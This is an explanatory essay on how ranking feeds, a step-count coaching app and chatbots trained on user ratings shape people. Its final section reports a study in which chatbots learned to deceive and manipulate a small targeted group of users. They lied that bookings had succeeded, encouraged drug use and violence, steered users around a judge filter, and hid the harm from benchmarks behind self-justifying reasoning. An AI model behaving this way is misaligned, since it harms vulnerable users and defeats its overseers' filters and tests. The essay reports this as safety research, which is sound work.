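In the summer of 2023, when Twitter became X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without the platform's cooperation (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). A smaller group installed an extension that recorded posts from both feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The ranked feed had fewer posts from news organisations (11.3%, compared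 with 26.7%) and more from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%).

### What people did

Ranking keeps people on a platform longer. The University of Texas at Austin reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user in the United States, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group spent about a fifth less time than the ranked group. Iyer notes that they used TikTok and YouTube more, so some of that time went to other platforms.

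On X, switching people from the chronological to the ranked feed increased their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. The reverse switch reduced engagement by about 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Spending more time on a feed doesn't show that anyone's tastes have changed, but Gauthier and colleagues also looked at whom users chose to follow, which affects what they see later. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those moved to the ranked feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

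The researchers then reconstructed what these users' chronological feeds would contain. After exposure to the ranking, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher. This form of the feedback loop doesn't require retraining. The ranking shows someone an account, they follow it, and its posts keep appearing in their feed even after they turn the ranking off.

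### What people came to believe

The Meta experiments detected no effect on political attitudes. Guess and colleagues measured disagreement over issues, political knowledge and *affective polarisation* (hostility towards the opposing party), and found no significant change in any of them over the three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* found no measurable effect on eight attitudes chosen in advance, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. A third experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which reduced participants' knowledge of the news but didn't significantly change their political attitudes.

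The smallest change in affective polarisation these studies could detect was about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or about 0.026 a year, so the experiments could miss an effect equal to a year of that growth.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; later version published in *Science*, 2025) reports an experiment that targeted hostile content directly. A browser extension sent participants' X feeds to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three.

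Of the 1,256 people who finished the study, 727 were in a test that moved hostile posts down the feed and 529 were in a test that added more. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Moving hostile posts down raised warmth by 2.11 degrees and adding more lowered it by 2.48, each compared with that test's own control group. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in American partisan feeling.

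The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for reducing hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be very small. One intervention cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the other raised it by 23%, yet their effects were about the same size. Participants reported less anger and sadness while using the reduced feed, but their emotions showed no significant difference in the survey afterwards. The researchers didn't measure participants' feelings about the other party after that survey, so nobody knows how long the warmer feelings lasted.

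Most participants didn't notice the influence, so few could have objected to it. Across all groups, 74% said the extension had made no difference to their experience. The 2024 version of the paper also found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, so the company might not have noticed the influence from its usual engagement measures either.

This experiment shows that reordering a feed can change how people feel, but not that X's ranking had done so, because the researchers chose what to move. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking. Among people who started on the chronological feed, turning the ranking on shifted a combined measure of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. These users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal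 investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, favourably.

Party identification and affective polarisation did not change. The researchers think these may be too settled to move in seven weeks, whereas people have weaker views on current events. The study shows that the feed influenced users, but not whether the ranking favoured conservative posts because they attracted engagement, because of the owner's preferences, or for some other reason.

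*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested slanted and balanced recommendations of videos about gun policy and the minimum wage in three studies, and found limited effects on attitudes.

### Why turning the ranking off changed so little

The experiments at Meta may have produced null results because three months was too short. The X experiments found changes within one week and within seven weeks, so short trials can detect some effects. But they changed different feeds from Meta's, and Gauthier and colleagues' study found effects on different attitudes. Nobody has repeated Meta's experiment over several years, and the slow amplification in Kalimeris and colleagues' model might take that long to appear.

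Another explanation is that the ranking had already changed participants' views before the experiment. The Meta participants had been using ranked feeds, so removing the ranking tested only whether its effects wore off. Gauthier and colleagues could test this explanation because 24% of their participants had been using the chronological feed. Turning the ranking on changed people's views, but turning it off for people already using it did not change their views back. A small sample is unlikely to explain the second result, since about 3,760 people took part in that comparison and only about 1,200 in the other.

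The accounts people followed could plausibly explain the asymmetry. However, people had chosen their original feed themselves, and those who picked the chronological one may differ in ways that made them react more strongly. The researchers still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. A cleaner test would randomly assign new users to a feed when they join, then switch some of them later.

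The experiments changed one person's feed but not their friends' feeds, which may also matter. A participant with a chronological feed still saw posts from people who had been reading and reacting to ranked feeds. If ranking encourages people to write angrier posts because those posts get more attention, everyone in the experiment sees angrier posts, including the control group. Milli and colleagues raise a similar problem with their audit, since the latest posts they used as a baseline could already reflect the ranking's effect on what people write.

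None of these experiments tested that explanation. To test it, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole groups of connected users and compare them with groups that have little contact with them. Even then, they might miss influence on journalists and politicians who write for the whole platform.

Politics may also have made up too little of the feed for any change to matter. It accounted for about 13.5% of what participants saw on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram, compared with roughly half of the posts in Gauthier and colleagues' sample from X. People also get political news from television, friends and other websites. The contrast between X and the other two platforms fits this explanation, but the platforms differ in too many other ways for the contrast to be a test of it.

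In another part of the Meta project, researchers tested a stronger intervention by paying some users to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. According to Gauthier and colleagues, deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' preset significance threshold. Deactivation also removes friends, groups and advertising, so it can't isolate the effect of ranking.

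### When clicks and stated wishes disagree

A feed that maximises engagement treats behaviour as evidence of what people want. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences*, and those that people report when asked *stated preferences*. In their Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see more posts like each one they were shown.

Users preferred the ranked posts to the latest ones by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political posts. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore held people's attention without giving them the political posts they said they wanted.

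Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's roughly 20 posts by these answers and kept the top ten. The new list contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's ranking, mainly because it dropped posts from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed reordered this way may therefore be more pleasant but also more one-sided.

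That result could partly reflect the small pool of posts, half of which came from the engagement ranking. A platform choosing from millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, the list became less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

Many platforms already collect some stated preferences, by surveying users about how interested they are in a post or offering a button to see less of something. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies train models to predict the survey answers and use those predictions in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can improve retention, meaning more users keep coming back, so a company may have a commercial reason to pay attention to what people say they want.

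Social media feeds still rely mainly on engagement. Every session produces clicks and viewing times, but few people answer surveys or press feedback buttons, so companies have much less data about what users say they want. Studies have found that users struggle to make recommendations match their wishes even when they have controls. Companies also earn more from advertising when users stay longer, so they have less reason to act on feedback if doing so would shorten visits.

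Milli and colleagues surveyed users at one point in time, so their results can't show whether the feed had already shaped what users said they wanted. Surveys are most useful when people keep clicking on things they would rather not see, because the company can then see that their answers differ from their clicks.

### European rules on manipulative and addictive design

The European Union's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce serious risks from their services, including risks to users' well-being, and offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that switching to this version may do little for someone whose ranked feed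 has already influenced whom they follow. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the act through addictive design. A confirmed breach can bring a fine of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's aim or only its effect, but a feedback loop that arises from ordinary retraining may not count as such a technique. The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026 that would deal with addictive design more directly.

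## Health apps built to change what their users do

HeartSteps, a phone app developed by American university researchers, is meant to change its users' behaviour, whereas a social media feed may change its users as a side effect of ranking posts. HeartSteps suggests short walks, measures the result with a wearable step counter, and in its later versions learns when to make the suggestion. According to MedPath's copy of a trial registration, people could join the trial only if they said they wanted to be more active.

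### Estimating the effect of one message

In an ordinary randomised trial, researchers assign each person once, to use the app or not, and compare the groups at the end. This can show whether the whole app works, but not which messages helped or when. In a *micro-randomised trial*, the app decides at random, many times for the same person, whether to send a message. Klasnja and colleagues proposed this design in *Micro-Randomized Trials* (2015) because theories of behaviour rarely specify when a prompt will help.

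In the first HeartSteps trial, 44 adults used the app for six weeks. Each of them picked five times of day when the app would choose at random whether to send a suggestion, either to take a walk or to break up a spell of sitting. Each time, the app had a 60% chance of sending one (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*). This came to 210 random choices per person.

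Suggestions are sent at random, so the half hours that follow one should be similar on average to those that don't in weather, mood and workload. The difference in average steps between the two groups therefore estimates the effect of a suggestion, and researchers can track that estimate over the weeks.

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports that suggestions to walk or to break up sitting, taken together, added 35 steps to an average of 253 in the next half hour, a 14% rise that narrowly missed statistical significance. Walking suggestions added 59 steps, or 24%, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. The effect of walking suggestions fell steeply during the trial. At the start, each one added 271 steps, which more than doubled the count. *Daily motivational text messages to promote physical activity*, a micro-randomised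 trial with 93 students, also found an effect that shrank with time.

People may have grown used to the messages and stopped responding, or they may have started walking without a prompt. In the second case, the effect faded because the app had worked. Suppose someone takes 250 steps in an ordinary half hour and 500 after a suggestion. If they later take 400 in either case, the measured effect has fallen from 250 steps to zero, even though they walk more without a prompt. Gotzian (2023), in a master's thesis that models both processes, notes that participants' overall steps stayed constant while the immediate effect shrank. A mixture of the two processes could explain this, but the trial had no group without the app to help distinguish them.

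### Allowing for the burden of messages

Each message interrupts someone, and people respond less to a message when they have recently received many others. A rule based only on the immediate benefit of each message doesn't account for these effects, so it sends too many.

In an invented example, a suggestion adds 100 steps, minus 45 for each unit of burden on the user. The burden halves from one decision point to the next, then rises by 1 if the app sent a suggestion at the earlier one. The table shows the steps gained at ten decision points, which cover two days.

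| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send every time | 100 | 55 | 33 | 21 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 280 |
| Send every other time | 100 | – | 78 | – | 72 | – | 70 | – | 70 | – | 390 |

The myopic rule sends a message every time, because the immediate gain is always above zero. Alternating between sending and skipping would halve the number of messages and produce 110 more steps. Once that pattern has settled, an extra message at a skipped point would add 40 steps immediately but reduce the steps gained from later messages by about 60. A longer horizon protects the user here, as it did in the clickbait example.

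Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, built a similar calculation into the second version of the app, for people with mildly raised blood pressure. The algorithm keeps a burden score, x, which the researchers call dosage:

next x = 0.95x + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision point, and 0.95x if it hasn't

With five decision points a day, a message loses half its weight in just under three days.

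For each person, the algorithm also estimates how much a suggestion helps in different circumstances, such as at home or elsewhere, and updates the estimate every night. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next half hour. The algorithm sends a suggestion with probability

P(immediate benefit > η(x))

where η(x) is the estimated loss of future reward from sending a message at burden x. If η is 0, the rule is myopic. The researchers also set upper and lower limits on the probability, so the app never stopped trying both options. One person's step counts are too noisy to reveal long-term effects quickly, so they relied on data from the first trial to estimate η.

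Liao and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated versions of 37 people from the first trial. It earned more reward than a myopic algorithm for 29 of them. But it also estimated the immediate effect of a message more robustly, so the burden adjustment may not explain all of the difference. In an early pilot with eight people, the adjustment was too slow. One participant who responded strongly received many suggestions, and their response began to weaken around 10 July, but the algorithm didn't start sending fewer until about 16 July.

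An algorithm can also seem to have learned something about a person when it has only responded to noise in the data. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined the records of 91 HeartSteps users. For 18 of the 63 users with enough data, the algorithm appeared to have learned that one option was nearly always better. The researchers then ran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of these users for whom messages made no difference. In about a fifth of the runs, the same pattern appeared for at least 18 users.

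However, messages seemed to help 17 of the 18 people consistently, and no simulated run produced that many people with this pattern, so some of the learning was probably real. The algorithm's apparent adjustment to how much people used the app was no stronger than chance would produce.

### What a step count leaves out

The HeartSteps reward covers only half an hour. If a suggestion at five o'clock prompts a walk that the person would otherwise have taken at six, the reward rises although the day's step total doesn't.

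Extra steps may also fail to improve the health measures that people care about. In *The HealtheSteps™ lifestyle prescription program to improve physical activity*, participants were walking 3,132 more steps a day than a comparison group after six months, but the trial detected no difference in weight, blood pressure or self-rated health. With only 118 people in the analysis, the estimate for systolic blood pressure was compatible with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 5, so the trial could have missed a useful benefit. A pilot study of inactive older adults with hypertension, *Increasing Lifestyle Walking by 3000 Steps per Day Reduces Blood Pressure*, did find a reduction in blood pressure.

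*Precision Physical Activity Prescription via Reinforcement Learning for Functional Actions* (Lin, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats steps as a means to better health instead of the goal. Its algorithm uses months of step counts and repeated health measurements to learn which pattern of daily steps is associated with the lowest risk of heart and metabolic disease. Because it learns from existing records, the pattern it finds may not be what lowers the risk.

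People don't always wear the sensor, and the missing data cause a different problem. Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*, explain that the app sent no prompts about sitting if the server had received no recent data from the watch. But the researchers stored only one yes-or-no record of whether a person was available, so they can't tell an unworn watch from a do-not-disturb setting. The algorithm that timed walking suggestions skipped decision points with missing step counts, so it doesn't register a bad result if an irritating message leads someone to take the watch off.

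Dropout can even look like success if it raises the average among the users who remain. In *Cardiac Patients' Walking Activity Determined by a Step Counter in Cardiac Telerehabilitation*, the average rose from 5,191 steps a day in the first week to 7,890 after a year. Patients with low counts were more likely to stop using the counter, which may explain some or all of the rise.

People can also start to pursue a higher count for its own sake. The researchers in the blood pressure pilot covered the counter's display with opaque tape during the baseline week so that seeing the total wouldn't affect how much people walked. Someone who cares about the total may pace around the kitchen before midnight, which is still exercise, or skip a swim because the counter won't record it. Wrist sensors also pick up some hand movements, so a user could raise the count while sitting down.

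### Larger and longer trials

Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, ran a much larger trial at Google with 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers. For 60 days, one group received no messages and three groups received one a day. The app chose the messages at random for the first of these three groups, and by a fixed rule based on a survey about barriers to exercise for the second. For the third, the messages were chosen by an algorithm that learned from the number of steps people took in the 24 hours after each one. This longer window makes the algorithm less likely to be rewarded for a message that only changes the time of a walk.

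In the first month, people who got the learned messages took 296 more steps a day than those who got none, and 218 more than those who got random ones. In the second month the gaps were 210 and 147 steps, and the gap with random messages was no longer statistically significant. Neither random messages nor the fixed rule had a detectable advantage over no messages.

A gain of 210 steps is about 4% of what participants walked before the trial. The analysis covered 7,711 people, after the researchers excluded those who were too active to qualify or had too little step data. It included 55% of the group without messages and 59% of the group with learned messages. Part of such a small gain could therefore reflect differences in who kept wearing the tracker.

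PEARL's algorithm was myopic, but it couldn't send too many messages because it always sent one a day. It chose only the message's theme and whether to send it in the morning or the afternoon.

Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake*, tested app notifications on 287 people with hypertension for six months. The app tailored the messages to factors such as the weather and time of day, but didn't learn from users' responses. Activity messages raised the number of steps in the next hour by an estimated 1%, with a confidence interval from −2% to 4%. The wider programme, which included goal-setting and feedback, increased activity and reduced salt intake, but didn't lower blood pressure more than self-monitoring alone.

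### Consent, randomisation, sensors and limits

HeartSteps differs from most social media feeds in that its users agreed to a named goal, the app made some of its choices at random, a sensor supplied the reward, and the researchers limited contact. Each of these differences helps, but none is enough by itself.

Consent has to cover an app's methods as well as its goal, and users need a way to withdraw that consent later. The newest HeartSteps trial, with 60 heart patients, includes components intended to improve how people feel about physical activity, according to DecenTrialz's copy of the trial's registration. *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)* tested walking suggestions with animated pictures of cute animals for a similar purpose. Many people would be glad to enjoy walking more, and researchers can ask them beforehand.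 But an app could pursue the same agreed goal of more steps by making people feel guilty whenever they sat down.

Randomised trials can show what messages do only to the outcomes that researchers record. Social media companies also run randomised tests, and often judge them by engagement. In Golbus and colleagues' trial, messages about diet had no detectable effect on the low-salt choices people recorded over the next day, but nearly doubled use of the app within an hour. The researchers wanted that rise, because the messages encouraged people to look up foods in the app. However, a company that measured only app use would have counted the messages as a success.

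Micro-randomisation can also miss slow changes. If months of prompts made someone dislike walking in general, their steps might fall equally with and without a message, leaving the difference unchanged. Detecting this requires a comparison group that receives no messages, as in PEARL.

A step counter's accuracy does not depend on how pleasant a message is. Ratings are less dependable. In PEARL's exit survey, 49% of respondents who had received no messages said they would recommend the messages to friends or family. But measuring behaviour instead of opinion does not always protect users, since a feed can raise viewing time in ways they regret. The step counter helps in HeartSteps because the main way a short text can raise the count is by getting people to walk, which is what they signed up for. Gazi and colleagues also list engagement with the app and people's feelings about activity as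 possible rewards for HeartSteps, but using those would give up some of this protection.

Limiting how often an app contacts its users reduces the burden on them, but the limits are hard to apply to everyone. HeartSteps aimed for an average of 1.5 prompts a day about sitting, left at least an hour between notifications, and let users set do-not-disturb times. Meng and colleagues found that the app met the target on average but not for every user.

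Limits can also conflict with randomisation, because the app has to keep sending some messages to learn whether they help. One person in Liao and colleagues' pilot walked less after the first week, and the algorithm's estimate of the benefit of sending suggestions fell below zero. The algorithm still had a 20% to 40% chance of sending one at each decision point, which the researchers thought was probably too high.

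A cap on the number of messages also doesn't control their content. In PEARL, a language model wrote about a third of the messages, but behavioural experts checked them before the trial. An AI health coach that writes replies in an open-ended conversation has no such check and may have no daily limit. If its developers train it on users' ratings instead of sensor data, it can earn reward by pleasing users without making them more active.

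## Chat models trained on simulated user feedback

In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded bad advice. Companies usually pay people to rate a chatbot's replies, but ratings from their own users are free and plentiful, and can help a company adapt the chatbot to each person and keep people using it.

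### The training loop

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer, Meta, had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Training repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to many simulated users, each with a different opening message.
2. A second language model takes the user's place and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The program labels the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignores the rest. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
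4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) adjusts the chatbot so that replies like the thumbs-up ones become more likely and replies like the thumbs-down ones less likely.

The loop then repeats with the updated chatbot until the ratings stop rising. KTO suits this kind of data because it learns from single replies labelled good or bad. Many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message, which users rarely do.

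Repeating this loop can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour. Suppose a user wants to hear that one cigarette won't hurt. The original chatbot nearly always advises against it, but some of its replies are softer than others by chance. The softer ones get better ratings, so the next version is softer on average, and its softest replies go further still. This can happen without any version planning it. Williams and colleagues had not been sure that it would, since the best-rated replies were often ones that the model's earlier safety training had made very unlikely, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

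The harmful behaviour also appeared in very short conversations, with only one or two rated replies each. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbots did not become much more harmful.

### What the chatbots learned

The researchers built four kinds of conversation, which they call environments, covering 28 topics and 128,000 opening messages.

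| Environment | Topics | Opening messages | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | Discouraged harmful behaviour | Encouraged drug use, violence and theft |
| Booking help | 4 | 12,800 | Admitted that the booking had failed | Lied that it had worked, or steered the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky act | 8 | 25,600 | Mostly gave sound advice | Left out the risks, and many more users went ahead |
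| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | Often agreed with the user | Agreed with even the most extreme views |

In the therapy-talk conversations, simulated users want approval for something they know is bad for them. One user, a chef who has survived an overdose, is thinking of taking heroin again before a critic's visit, and the trained chatbot told him it was a great idea. Among users who rewarded such replies, the share of conversations on the most dangerous topics that were harmful rose to 100%.

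In the booking task, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, table or ticket, but the booking system always returns an error that the user can't see. Users give low ratings when the chatbot tells them about the error, so the trained chatbot hid it. For example, it told a couple that it had reserved a table for their anniversary.

The risky acts included smoking, gambling and skipping medication. The simulated users are undecided about these acts. Those who go ahead always have a good experience and may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot can therefore get a better rating for its second reply by using its first to change what the user does. Kasirzadeh and Evans found the same kind of route in their diagram of a news recommender, where one article changes the reader, who then clicks on the next. In the other three environments, the chatbot mostly exploits what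 the user already rewards.

### Targeting 2% of users

So far, every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning that harmful replies could get good ratings from them. That is unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people would rate a chatbot that helped them stop drinking higher than one that told them to carry on. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable and non-gameable users. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, similar to the notes that some assistants keep about their users. The profiles described gameable users as trusting or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

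When only 2% of the users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their profiles. It gave them harmful replies about as often as when they made up a much larger share of users, and it treated the other 98% properly. The researchers illustrated this with two almost identical profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. The chatbot offered to help him find the causes of his anger when the profile described him as open to feedback, but told him to shout more when the profile described him as believing that the chatbot was infallible.

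A chatbot that treats everyone alike can't get the best rating from both groups, so training favours one that distinguishes between them. The researchers compare the result to a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but this behaviour came from ordinary training on ratings. A chatbot has less opportunity to learn such behaviour from paid raters, because it generally has no information about the person who will rate its reply. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but not ones aimed at an individual.

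Gameable users may be at risk even if they are a small share of all users. In a blog post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of gameable users probably matters more than their percentage. In a service with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people. Similarly, a model can learn facts about Paris even if Paris makes up a tiny part of its training data.

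### Why averages hide the harm

Suppose 10,000 people use a therapy chatbot, 200 of them are gameable, and the chatbot gives harmful replies only to those 200. Then 2% of conversations are harmful, and a reviewer who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of finding none of the harmful ones. If the same people use a general assistant, and one conversation in 50 resembles therapy, the harmful share falls to 0.04% and the reviewer's chance of finding none rises to 98%.

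The company's own figures could look better than before. Say that the other users give a rating of 8 throughout, while gameable users give 4 to sound advice and 9 to encouragement. The average rating is

0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92 before training
0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02 after training

The harm to 200 people shows up as a small rise in satisfaction.

### How clear the clues have to be

A profile that calls someone gullible is an unusually clear clue, so Williams and colleagues also tested weaker clues, with half of the users gameable. In one test, the only difference between the profiles was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original profiles. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may at first have made the model more careful.

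In other tests, the chatbot had no user profile. When the opening messages differed only slightly, it struggled to tell users apart from one message but did better after a second. When the two groups' opening messages were identical, it had to work out which group a user belonged to during the conversation, and it often guessed wrong. The published version of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports that in these harder tests, 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users were harmful.

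A chatbot that can't be sure has to weigh the possible ratings. Continuing the invented example, suppose that users who aren't gameable give encouragement a rating of 2. If p is the chance that this user is gameable, encouragement has the higher expected rating when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 6/11, or about 55%. If half of all users are gameable, a faint clue is enough. If only 2% are, the clue has to be about 59 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. A profile stating that someone believes everything the chatbot tells them might meet that standard, but a slightly hesitant message would not.

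The researchers tested rare gameable users with clear clues, and common ones with subtle clues, but not rare users with subtle clues. The untested combination may be closer to a real service, though an assistant that remembers months of conversation would have much more information about the user than one message provides.

### Added safety data

One possible remedy is to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Williams and colleagues tried this with two public datasets in which people had marked the less harmful of two replies. This reduced harm slightly in some environments but didn't help much, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the training data. Those examples teach the chatbot how to behave in general but don't contradict what it learns about a particular group of users.

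### Filtering by a judge

The second remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving the model a plain instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of two helpful versions did not add together when they were combined.

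It failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge correctly removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot became harmful anyway. The researchers attribute this to what it learned from the remaining conversations. Among replies mild enough to pass, the slightly more permissive ones had better ratings, and the chatbot extended that pattern to replies much worse than any it had trained on. If this is right, removing every harmful example from a set of ratings isn't enough. A developer would also have to check that raters don't consistently prefer the more permissive of two acceptable replies.

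The developer should at least have been able to see this failure. In therapy talk, the share of conversations that the judge rejected rose to nearly 100% during training, which would have given a company tracking it a clear reason to stop.

In booking help, the judge blocked lies about successful bookings, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but wondered whether the subtitles would be tiring. The original model mentioned a technical problem. The model trained on ratings invented a price and dates, and the one trained with the filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a trailer first. The last reply contains no false statement, so a judge has little to object to, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the errors. Users would probably have discovered a false booking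 eventually, but they may never learn why they were talked out of buying a ticket.

GPT-4o-mini also scored most of the final results, using different instructions. Any manipulation too subtle for both the filter and the scoring to detect would make the filter look better than it was.

### What standard tests missed

The researchers ran the trained chatbots through three public tests. The first measures how far a chatbot's answers to quiz questions shift when the user hints at an answer. The second measures whether its comments on a poem, argument or mathematical solution become more flattering when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the third, the chatbot finishes 400 sentences, 25 times each, and the score is the number of sentences that led to at least one toxic ending. Lower scores are better.

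| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on a risky act | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

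Two of the chatbots scored noticeably worse than the original on at least two tests. The one that targeted 2% of its users scored about the same as the original. The one with added safety data scored best, although it still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. A company that relied on these tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

This is partly because the test questions don't include the clue that triggers the behaviour. The tests also measure different things, since a chatbot can lie about a restaurant booking and still answer quiz questions honestly. The harmful habits carried over to new topics within the same environment and sometimes to other environments. For instance, the chatbot trained on risky acts consistently lied about bookings.

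A judge model could catch the more obvious cases if it read conversations like those used in training, but only the developer has such conversations. A reader of the blog post suggested rerunning the tests with each user's stored profile included. The researchers replied that this would be cheap enough to do regularly and would probably catch some of the harm, but not all.

### Reasoning that justifies the reward

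Williams and colleagues also asked the trained chatbots to write out their reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before replying. Training had never included such reasoning, so the ratings had not directly shaped it. Yet the chatbots nearly always ended their reasoning by justifying the behaviour that had earned good ratings. The researchers call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning* (RL is reinforcement learning), after the human habit of finding reasons for what one already wants to do.

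To see how far the chatbot would go, the researchers wrote a user profile in which thousands of doctors were certain that the user would die if he took methamphetamine. They asked the chatbot 20 times whether he should take it. In most of its answers, the chatbot dismissed the doctors or misread their warning in its written reasoning, then recommended the drug. It advised against the drug once, the only case in the study where written reasoning led the chatbot to drop a harmful recommendation. When asked in general terms whether recommending drug use could ever be excusable, the same chatbot said no.

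Occasionally the chatbot's reasoning was openly exploitative. In one conversation about an expensive handbag, the chatbot noted in its reasoning that the user was easily influenced and set out to make her dependent on it. More often, the reasoning presented the harmful advice as good for the user. A developer monitoring a chatbot's reasoning for bad intentions would therefore mostly find concern for the user's welfare.

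These examples don't establish what caused the replies. The chatbot was small, and the researchers had to instruct it insistently to keep asking why it wanted each goal, because its reasoning was otherwise too vague to interpret. It may have written some of that reasoning only to satisfy the instruction. Writing out the reasoning could also change the chatbot's behaviour. In booking help, the chatbot with a scratchpad still hid the error but stopped inventing a successful booking.

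### How realistic the experiment was

The obvious objection is that the researchers created the weakness that the chatbots exploited. They told the model playing a gameable overspender that this user wanted approval for overspending. In the simulations, the booking system never worked and risky acts always turned out well. Simulated gameable users also reward harmful encouragement every time, whereas a real person might reward it on a bad evening and regret it the next morning.

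Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, and that measuring how often it does would take experiments in real use. They argue that a small minority of real users giving ratings of this kind is enough for it to emerge. They give several reasons to expect such ratings: people like to have their views confirmed, they often rate a reply before its bad effects appear, they can't see everything a chatbot does, and a few might reward harmful replies on purpose.

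They add that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also cite a separate 2024 study in which training on human ratings made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. That study had real raters, though the stakes were lower.

This reply is convincing within limits. The experiment shows that a chatbot trained with a simple method will learn to find and exploit users whose feedback can be gamed, if there are enough of them and it can recognise them. It gives no estimate of how many real users are like this, or how reliably they would reward harmful behaviour. Real ratings would also be noisier and rarer, which should slow the process.

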